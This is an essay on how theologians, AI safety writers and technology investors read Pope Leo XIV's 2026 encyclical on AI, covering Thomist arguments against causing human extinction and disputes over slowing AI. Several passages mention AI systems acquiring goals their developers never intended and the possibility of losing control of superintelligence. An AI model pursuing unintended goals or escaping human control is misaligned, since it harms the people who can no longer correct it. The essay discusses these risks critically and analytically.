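The last questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar asked about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI and postpone superintelligence until 2040. She asked what obstacles it faced from the standpoints of ethics, theology, security and policy. Time was short, so the moderator passed the question only to Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, and Green and Baggot did not get to answer. Dumbacher did not know the proposal and noted that people dispute whether superintelligence is attainable.

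UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) argues that Leo should make more of the Catholic idea that the human intellect grasps what things are, while machines only piece data together. Despite its headline, the article does not fault him for neglecting catastrophe. It praises his good sense, notes that he is "no doomer", and mocks executives whose dire warnings double as advertising. A fuller treatment of the intellect would have improved the debate about machine consciousness but done little for the debate about danger, because a machine can be hard to stop even if it understands nothing.

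### Extinction as a secular apocalypse

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who writes for the Jesuit magazine *America*, argues in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* (2026) that a central theme of the encyclical is its response to the "secular apocalypses" of AI culture. A religious apocalypse reveals how history will end, and in a secular version, a machine takes God's place and either perfects humanity or destroys it.

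The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* gives this reading some support. Paragraph 675 warns that before Christ returns, a religious deception will offer people an apparent solution to their problems if they abandon the truth. Paragraph 676 rejects any claim to achieve within history a hope that only God can fulfil beyond it, and condemns "secular messianism". A company's promise to abolish death by 2040 could reasonably be read as an example of such a claim.

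These paragraphs are a much poorer fit for people who fear AI. Most of them do not claim to know how history must end, and a warning is not false just because it resembles a religious story. Schneider's description better fits people who treat doom as certain, or who expect a near-perfect future once humanity has survived the danger.

### Could humanity end before God ends history?

Christians believe that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. According to paragraphs 673 to 677 of the *Catechism*, this could happen at any moment, nobody can know the date, and the Church must first pass through a final trial. God's kingdom will come through his victory over a last outbreak of evil, after a "final cosmic upheaval", rather than through steady progress.

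A Catholic might infer that human extinction is impossible. If Christ will return to judge the living, some people must be alive at that time. He also promised to be with his followers until the end of the age, which seems to imply that some of them will still be alive then.

This inference offers limited comfort, because at most it rules out a gap between the last human death and Christ's return. Christ could return when a catastrophe has left only a few thousand survivors, or on the day one would have killed everyone. The *Catechism* does not identify the cause of the final upheaval, so it does not rule out a human-made one.

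A reader's comment on *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the pope would find an AI takeover hard to reconcile with the Second Coming, though nuclear war might be compatible with it. But if both killed everyone, they would raise the same difficulty. Leo has since told reporters that AI must not reach a point where it could "destroy humanity", so he apparently does not think his faith makes that impossible.

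In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener asks whether God would let creatures made in his image die out, and recalls God's promise to Noah never again to destroy all life by a flood. He answers that if God has permitted all the misery people already know, he might permit extinction too. Riedener also sees a hint that people may destroy themselves in the Book of Revelation, where nations gather for war shortly before earth and heaven disappear. But the passage hardly supports him, because fire from heaven consumes the armies.

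Even a firm promise of survival would not excuse carelessness. In the Acts of the Apostles, an angel assures Saint Paul during a storm that nobody on his ship will die. When the sailors try to escape in the ship's boat, Paul warns that the others cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. He expects God to keep the promise with the help of a competent crew. In the Gospels, the devil quotes a psalm to persuade Jesus that angels will catch him if he jumps from the Temple. Jesus replies that people must not put God to the test. A company that released a dangerous system and trusted God to prevent the worst would be putting God to the test in the same way, while endangering everyone else.

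Aquinas taught that God ordinarily governs the world through created causes, including human choices. In Riedener's example, Christians who trust God still stop at red lights and check their brakes. Belief in providence can console them after an accident, but nobody knows God's reasons well enough to base their driving on them.

Dominic Roser co-edited the book containing the final version of Riedener's argument, *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022). Roser suggests that Christianity justifies giving up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable because he thinks faith in God should call for either full caution or none. He is right when it comes to safety measures, but Roser's idea makes sense as advice about anxiety. A safety researcher can work hard all week and still rest on Sunday because she does not think the world depends on her alone.

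Leo similarly joins trust in God with human effort in his encyclical. According to Word on Fire's *Pope Leo XIV's First Encyclical* (2026), he calls for regulation and international cooperation, then ends by asking readers to trust God as Mary did in troubled times. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay for a Catholic publication, discusses how people can cooperate with God in an age of human-made existential risks. The essay came out of research into whether Christian imagination could make people feel closer to their descendants, and so more willing to make sacrifices for them.

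### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

Riedener gives three reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humanity to drive itself extinct, none of which requires adding up the happiness of future people.

The first argument comes from natural law. Aquinas thought that people can learn something of God's plan from their natural inclinations, which include staying alive, raising children and seeking the truth about God. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity caused its own extinction, it would permanently fail in every part of its purpose.

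Riedener's next reason is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin because proud people reach for powers that belong to God. In most scenarios of self-inflicted extinction, people lose control of a technology they thought they had mastered. Their overconfidence amounts to deciding matters of life and death on an enormous scale, which Aquinas reserved for God.

Finally, Riedener appeals to the special value of human beings. Aquinas held that they alone among bodily creatures can know God and so bear his image. On his view, a world without people would lack a whole kind of goodness. A standard utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, would consider a flourishing civilisation better than one lizard enjoying the sun, but only in degree.

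Riedener argues that AI developers can act wrongly without intending to kill anyone, as a professor does who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting. Aquinas allowed people to cause some harms that they foresee but do not intend, as when a person kills an attacker in self-defence. But he held that a person who kills by accident, without having taken "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide. The harm must also be proportionate to the good and necessary for achieving it. Riedener thinks that safety research and international agreements would sacrifice little of the benefits expected from dangerous technologies, so neglecting them is wrong.

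Levin made a similar point on Catholic Futurist about experiments that make viruses deadlier in order to study them. He said even supporters of this research would condemn a laboratory that did it without gloves or masks, because that would endanger billions of innocent people.

Riedener concludes that preventing extinction is a different kind of duty from charity. Christians may help their own neighbours before strangers, but they may not poison a well, even if its victims live far away or will be born later. Giving generously to the poor does not make up for reckless behaviour either.

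### How well the argument works

The argument from natural law is the weakest. Riedener admits that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate. In his book on marriage, Augustine responded to critics who asked what would become of the human race if everyone abstained from sex. He wished that everyone would, because the City of God would fill up sooner and the world would end sooner. One of the Church's greatest theologians was therefore content for humanity to die out, provided that it did so through holiness. This suggests that the wrong lies mainly in how extinction happens, and that causing it through recklessness with machines would still be wrong.

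The argument from pride avoids that difficulty, but it is not clear whose pride is involved. Riedener treats humanity as a single agent, which he grants may be controversial. A farmer in Malawi who died because of a system built in California would not have overestimated his control over anything. It seems fairer to blame the developers, their investors and the governments that let them proceed.

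Riedener suggests that ordinary Catholics have strong reasons to give money to reducing existential risk rather than to disaster relief. But the duty of due care falls most heavily on people who create the danger or could forbid it. For a parishioner in neither group, giving to a safety laboratory looks like charity rather than due care, and Aquinas would let her put her neighbours first.

The argument from human value needs another premise before it fully covers AI. Riedener limits his case to extinction in which no other intelligence takes humanity's place, but a superintelligent system that killed everyone might carry on. He leaves open whether the universe would then have lost its most valuable part or gained "a more perfect form of reason". The Vatican's account of machine intelligence supplies an answer, because if machines understand nothing, they cannot know God, and even a galaxy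 full of brilliant machines would not contain his image.

The secular argument and the Thomist one, with that premise added, compare like this:

| | Counting future lives | Riedener's argument, with the Vatican's view of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Why extinction is bad | It prevents a vast number of good lives | Humanity fails in its purpose, usurps God's power and removes his image from the world |
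| The duty | Do the most good | Take due care not to cause it |
| Murder or lying to prevent it | Right if the benefits are large enough | Forbidden |
| Machines replace humanity | Possibly an improvement, if the machines are happy | A loss that nothing else in the material world could make good |

The two arguments lead to much the same practical advice. Riedener recommends research, work for peace and political measures for AI safety, none of which requires anyone to break a moral rule. The arguments would lead to different conclusions in an emergency, for example if someone could stop a dangerous project only by murdering an innocent scientist.

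### Tiny probabilities and living people

Riedener begins with a calculation that shows why someone might distrust the secular argument. If humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, there will be 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of this future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much, on average, as saving a billion people for certain.

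By the same arithmetic, an extra chance of one in 50 billion would be worth two million lives. A government that accepted this reasoning could let a million people starve to pay for that chance. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 50 billion from no chance, so an official could justify almost any cruelty by inventing a probability that small.

Leo condemns something close to this in paragraph 117 of *Magnifica humanitas*. At the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, Baggot explained that the pope warns against sacrificing actual human beings for a vision of humanity's future. Baggot applied the warning to companies that use AI to screen IVF embryos for height or intelligence, which can lead parents to discard the embryos they don't choose. On the podcast he had also criticised the "utilitarian calculus" by which good people talk themselves into building weapons they believe are wrong. People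 who try to prevent extinction would deserve the same criticism if they treated the living as expendable, though Baggot was not criticising them.

Catholic teaching limits such reasoning by forbidding some acts whatever their results. It still allows people to weigh risks, and its rule about unintended harm requires them to compare the harm with the good. Aquinas thought that rare consequences do not make an act worse. Riedener disagrees, arguing that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they would hit someone only 5% of the time. He would judge risks by their expected value or something similar.

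His correction is reasonable, but it brings back the original problem, because a big enough loss can again outweigh any probability, however small. A Catholic could avoid this by saying that due care covers only dangers for which there is real evidence. A driver, for example, has to check the brakes but does not have to prepare for a meteorite. How much evidence is enough would be a prudential judgement.

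Many people who warn about AI can reply that they do not rely on tiny probabilities. Riedener cites an informal poll from 2008 in which risk experts put the chance of human extinction this century at 19%. In 2006, the British government's Stern Review assumed a 9.5% chance over 100 years, and a 2015 report put the combined risk from climate change, nuclear war and AI at 5% to 10%. These figures are old and rough, but Evan Hubinger recently estimated the risk from AI alone at above 10% within a decade.

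A danger of that size threatens people who are already alive, so people can find it unacceptable without considering the distant future. Hubinger may be badly wrong, and critics can challenge his evidence, but it would be unfair to say he is multiplying a tiny probability by the value of a hypothetical future.

The worry about tiny probabilities is still fair when applied to how much difference one person can make. A parishioner's $100 gift to a safety laboratory may reduce even a 10% danger by less than a billionth, while the same money would buy about twenty mosquito nets for children at risk of malaria. But a company deciding whether to train a dangerous system could change the danger by whole percentage points. Its directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they put living people first, because they would be putting living people at risk.

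## How do AI researchers and technologists read the Vatican's position?

Many people who study, build or invest in AI have commented on the Vatican's texts without sharing the Church's beliefs. Those who fear human extinction mostly welcomed Leo's encyclical but regretted what he left out. Some critics of the AI industry admired it with few reservations, and several investors mocked or attacked Leo.

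### Two reports in one week

*Antiqua et Nova* appeared in the same week of January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University compared the two in *AI at a Crossroads*, an essay for the Future of Being Human initiative, which he directs.

By Maynard's account, the scientists gave priority to dangers that people can study empirically, such as cyberattacks, misinformation, inequality caused by automation and the possible loss of control over advanced systems. The dicasteries worried more about the erosion of truth, the treatment of intelligence as a commodity and the loss of humanity in decisions. Maynard calls the scientists' concerns external threats and the Vatican's internal crises, and argues that they make each other worse. Fake videos, for example, start as a technical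 problem but can leave people no longer trusting that they share a reality. He concludes that AI safety and AI ethics have to develop together.

His division is a little too neat, because he mentions loss of control only when describing the scientists' report, and the dicasteries had also asked what would keep AI systems from working against people. A bigger difference is that the scientists tried to assess how likely each danger was, and reported that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. The dicasteries wrote mainly about what people owe one another, which does not depend on how likely the dangers are.

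### Levin's commentary

John-Clark Levin, who had lobbied the Vatican to study AGI, published a commentary on the day the encyclical appeared. He gives Leo "immense credit" for writing, in paragraph 98, that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them. Levin considers this the most important fact for anyone to know about AI, and compares a model to a creature grown in a laboratory. He thinks most AI risk follows from this fact, because training can give a model goals and abilities that its developers never intended.

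Levin is less happy with paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". He accepts this in the narrow theological sense he thinks Leo intended. But he expects ordinary readers to conclude that machines cannot do anything that requires deep understanding in a person, including dangerous things. He hopes Leo will clarify such terms in future. Leo could do so without changing doctrine, by adding that a machine which understands nothing may still be very dangerous.

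Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and Levin also suggests this may be why he left out some catastrophic risks that depend on technical capabilities, such as an AI system that designs a pandemic virus. Levin expects AGI within two to ten years, a range he attributes to scientists, and wants another encyclical before it arrives. But Leo could have mentioned extinction without a forecast, because he had already written that decisions about AI must take into account their impact "on all peoples and on future generations", and human extinction would harm both.

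The commentary is most critical of Leo's ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines. Levin thinks the pope confuses the process of deciding with the result. A soldier who sees a child holding a gun may agonise before firing, but it also matters whether the child was harmless and whether the child dies. Levin thinks a machine might make the right choice more consistently than soldiers do, even without a conscience.

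He then gives a strong argument for Leo's rule. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, one of the three officers who had to agree, refused. Dictators also fall when their troops refuse to shoot protesters, and an army of obedient robots would never refuse. The argument holds even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because it concerns the rare order that nobody should carry out. It also connects Leo's teaching on war with a catastrophe Leo does not discuss, a tyranny that its own soldiers could never bring down.

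### What other worried readers found missing

Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI and its dangers, summarised the encyclical paragraph by paragraph. In *RTMH*, he agreed with Leo that people can steer the technology and should not leave it to market incentives, and he praised paragraph 98. But he complained that in paragraph 99 Leo denies, mostly without argument, that AI systems can be minds, and so avoids asking what will happen when they are much smarter than people.

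The mathematician Olle Häggström also traces Leo's silence about extinction to paragraph 99. He fears that readers will take the silence to mean that the risk is too remote to deserve attention. He notes that, like Leo, secular critics of AI such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru deny that it is intelligent, often arguing that a language model only predicts the next word. Häggström replies that a brain consists only of atoms bumping into one another, yet intelligence emerges from it. Leo can reject this comparison because he believes that people also have immortal souls. Häggström thinks Leo is wrong about souls but respects his position as coherent.

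Paragraph 99 cannot be the whole explanation, because the dicasteries had denied that AI thinks and still discussed existential risk in the same document. Levin's explanation is more plausible, and so is that of Carlo Martinucci, a Catholic who puts the chance of doom at 10%. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Martinucci says readers expected the wrong thing, because Leo was writing about Catholic social doctrine in an age shaped by AI.

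These readers disagree about Leo's call for a slowdown. Levin finds it highly significant that a pope is open to one, and Häggström applauds the demand in paragraph 107 for politics "capable of slowing things down". Mowshowitz dismisses the same demand as obstruction because he thinks it would slow only the spread of AI through society, which he says helps no one. His objection fits paragraph 106, where Leo speaks of a slower pace "in adopting AI", which leaves developers free to go on training, but paragraph 107 does not limit the slowdown to adoption.

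In the chapter on war, Leo calls for an international agreement to curb the technological arms race. Mowshowitz also says that this call has the wrong target and that the agreement should cover the most advanced AI. This is fair criticism of that passage, where Leo is concerned with protecting civilians. But in paragraph 110 Leo condemns the race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which describes what the leading AI companies are doing.

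Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the denial of AI cognition "a punt of the highest order", according to Mowshowitz. Ball said he wanted the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the smartest beings on Earth, not to give machines souls. Catholic teaching answers part of this question. Leo writes that human dignity "does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position in life", so people would keep their full worth even if machines surpassed them. But he does not say how people could keep control of such machines, or what they should do if they could not.

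Transformer compares the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022, and says Leo never engages with companies' belief that they are creating a new species. One of the magazine's readers suggested that AI executives would have liked the encyclical less if Leo had insisted on independent testing before any company released an advanced model. Leo came closer to this in October, when he asked for independent oversight of AI's development as well as its use, but he has not said that release should depend on passing a test. Another reader objected that nobody knows whether progress will continue or level off, and that exaggerated warnings could backfire. A levelling off has become harder to believe in since May, as AI systems have settled famous problems in mathematics.

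The same complaint applies to jobs. Leo recommends retraining, which according to Transformer suits small-scale unemployment but not the mass replacement of workers that companies hope for. Levin adds the harder case of trucking. More than two million Americans drive large trucks, and US crashes involving such trucks kill over 5,000 people a year. He thinks self-driving systems could already prevent most of these deaths. Leo allows machines to take over dangerous tasks but wants the protection of employment to remain the general rule, and he does not say whether drivers' jobs or road safety should come first.

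Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather, were often kinder to Leo than Mowshowitz was. One of them, commenting on *RTMH*, thought the pope had taken the word "cultivated" from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and regretted that he had taken nothing else. He may have borrowed the word, but this is hard to prove because researchers had long described neural networks as grown. Bengio, who shares many of the book's fears, applauded the pope for speaking up.

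### Critics of the industry

Gary Marcus, who doubts that today's language models can lead to general intelligence, has been Leo's warmest admirer among AI experts. The day after meeting Leo in October 2026, Marcus called him "by far the clearest thinker on AI" among prominent world leaders and fully endorsed all five points of Leo's speech. Marcus trained as a cognitive scientist and has spent his career comparing natural and artificial intelligence. He sees intelligence as a collection of abilities, including verbal, mathematical and bodily ones, so he readily agrees that a fluent machine may lack much of what people have.

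But Marcus and Leo have different reasons for this view. Marcus would have to reconsider if engineers built a system with all the missing abilities, whereas the Vatican's dicasteries have said that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing tasks. Marcus's argument therefore supports Leo's view of current AI products but may not support it for future ones.

UnHerd praises the encyclical partly because the pope has nothing to sell, and borrows the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire warnings that work as advertising. An executive who warns that his product will put everyone out of work is also telling investors how good it is. Leo later rejected the suspicion that the specialists raising the alarm were doing this.

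The AI reporter Hayden Field (2026) argues in *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled* that Leo had good reasons not to mention superintelligence, a technology that many people insist is coming. In *Notes on Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical on AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the encyclical some of the clearest writing he had seen on the ethics of bringing AI into modern society.

Others suspected that Anthropic had used the pope, because its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the launch. Willison quotes a joke by Corey Quinn, a commentator on the computing industry, who called the encyclical the greatest "act of vendor lobbying" he had ever seen because the pope had turned a product's limitations into a spiritual treatise. By contrast, Mark Hurst (2026), who runs a technology forum, thought Olah had used the Vatican's podium to suggest that Anthropic's models were alive. Hurst saw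 this as a step towards the idolatry that Leo warns against.

Little in Leo's text supports Quinn's joke. In paragraph 99 he denies that AI systems feel joy or pain, while Olah said his team had found states that function like joy and fear. Leo also objects to companies choosing a system's morality by themselves, as Anthropic does.

Häggström writes that large parts of the encyclical are very likely AI-generated, citing analyses by Daniel Filan and by Linch, who thought Anthropic's Claude was the most likely assistant. Häggström uses AI in his own writing, but he is uneasy about a possibly misaligned system influencing a document that may shape how humanity deals with AI. If the analyses are right, Leo's signature still gives the encyclical its authority, as it would if a human assistant had drafted it. But its drafters would have relied on a technology whose values Leo says the public should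 be able to examine.

### The same text read in opposite ways

Commentators disagreed about whether Leo is a pessimist. The Week's press round-up, *AI* (2026), reports that Barton Swaim of The Wall Street Journal called the pope a "doomer". Russell Moore of Christianity Today thought Leo was worried about people becoming more like machines, not about machines outpacing people. Matthew Walther complained in The New York Times that Leo had not gone nearly far enough, saying that the moral of Babel is "Don't build it!" and that AI is "unambiguously evil".

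Leo's tone and his subjects lead readers to different conclusions. He writes about Babel and calls for AI to be disarmed, which sounds like a prophecy of disaster, but most of the harms he describes are familiar. His other texts make it easier to answer Walther than Swaim. He teaches that technology is not in itself a force "antagonistic to humanity", so he could not call all AI evil. But he has never said how likely he thinks disaster is, so he cannot easily show that he is not a doomer.

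Several passages are broad enough for opposing camps to use:

| Passage | What people who fear catastrophe can take from it | What critics of the industry can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 98: nobody fully understands how AI systems work | A system may have goals that nobody intended | Companies cannot support their promises about their products |
| Paragraph 99: AI imitates intelligence without understanding | Wording that may lead people to underestimate the danger | An answer to companies that market machines as minds |
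| Paragraph 107: politics must be able to slow AI down | More time to solve the technical problems | More time for the public to have a say |
| Speech of 30 October: a reliable system is worth more than a powerful one that nobody can control | A warning about superintelligence | A complaint about unreliable chatbots |

Max Tegmark and Marcus could therefore both leave the same meeting pleased with the pope, although they fear different things. The shared language helps them work together on inspections and liability. It would help less if a government asked whether to ban superintelligence or concentrate on faulty products, because each could quote Leo in support of his own answer.

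Readers also interpret the story of Babel in different ways. Mowshowitz could not see why Leo disapproves of the tower, though he later accepted that the pope was probably following Augustine, who contrasted a city built on love of God with one built on love of self. A commenter on *RTMH* offered a reading that fits the AI race better, in which the builders are proud but also afraid that they will be scattered over the earth if they do not build. AI companies likewise fear that China or another company will beat them. On this reading, Leo's image explains why people who know the danger keep building anyway.

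### Indifference and mockery

Many people in Silicon Valley dismissed the encyclical. The New York Times' *At the Epicenter of A.I., Pope Leo’s Warnings Are Dismissed* (2026) reported that it arrived as the region's AI enthusiasts were pursuing "their own spirituality through technology".

In November 2025 Leo called on AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded by posting a meme that mocked the pope, according to *What the Pope Said About A.I.* (2026). Andreessen had already written in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Catholic teaching can answer the second claim, because it distinguishes killing people from failing to save them. The first claim may well be true of a long delay, and Leo has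 not said how many such deaths a slowdown could justify.

Mowshowitz's survey includes two other reactions. The investor David Sacks warned against "handing governments sweeping power". Leo could partly agree, since he distrusts concentrated power in governments as well as in companies. Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing supersonic aircraft, called the encyclical a "bad take" and complained about clinging to jobs. Leo objects to companies that systematically sacrifice jobs for profit, but he does not ask anyone to preserve every existing job.

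### Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has attacked Leo on both religious and political grounds. According to Hale (2026), in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*, Thiel argued in private lectures in San Francisco that the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of history, will arrive as a regulator promising safety. He objects partly to the fear of catastrophe itself, reasoning that people frightened by nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI may accept a world government to protect them, and that its leader could then rule everyone.

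Thiel worked Leo's caution about AI into this theory. The lectures leaked, and in *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, Hale (2025) reported that Thiel also urged Vice President JD Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and simply pray for him. Thiel had put $15 million into a group supporting Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, so his opinions may have some political influence. When he took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, the Angelicum, a Dominican university there, distanced itself from the event.

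Thiel's later attacks were about China. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, he accused Pope Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. In Berlin that September, he said he was not calling the pope an agent, only a "useful idiot", and admitted that this might be too harsh. According to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026), he reasoned that China's Communist Party will not listen to the pope but some Americans might, so the pope's call for rules could slow only the United States.

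Catholic commentators have replied mostly by questioning Thiel's seriousness. The Italian commentator Francesco Sisci (2026), in *Thiel vuole fare l'antipapa?*, says Thiel is a cultural provocateur who has no real interest in a discussion with the Church and that the controversy gives him useful publicity. Sisci may be right, but a provocateur can still have a good argument. Hale, a Catholic writer, makes the better point that Thiel, in his Berlin interview, did not dispute a single sentence of the encyclical.

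One can answer much of the argument about China from Leo's texts. Thiel is right that the pope has more influence in America than in Beijing. But Leo asked for an international framework to curb the arms race, not for the United States to stop alone, and there is little sign that he has slowed any American company. And if the danger is a system that nobody can control, one built by Americans would threaten Americans too.

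The Antichrist argument is even weaker as an interpretation of Catholic belief. In the *Catechism*, the final deception requires people to abandon the truth, and data centre inspections do not require that. Thiel's suspicion would also apply to John XXIII, who proposed a worldwide public authority.

Thiel has found a real difficulty in that proposal. John XXIII insisted that nations must consent to such an authority, and Leo defends subsidiarity and fears concentrated power. But an institution strong enough to stop every government and company from building superintelligence would need to inspect and overrule them all, and a future ruler might misuse it. Leo asked in October for effective international institutions but did not explain how to keep them from becoming tyrannical.
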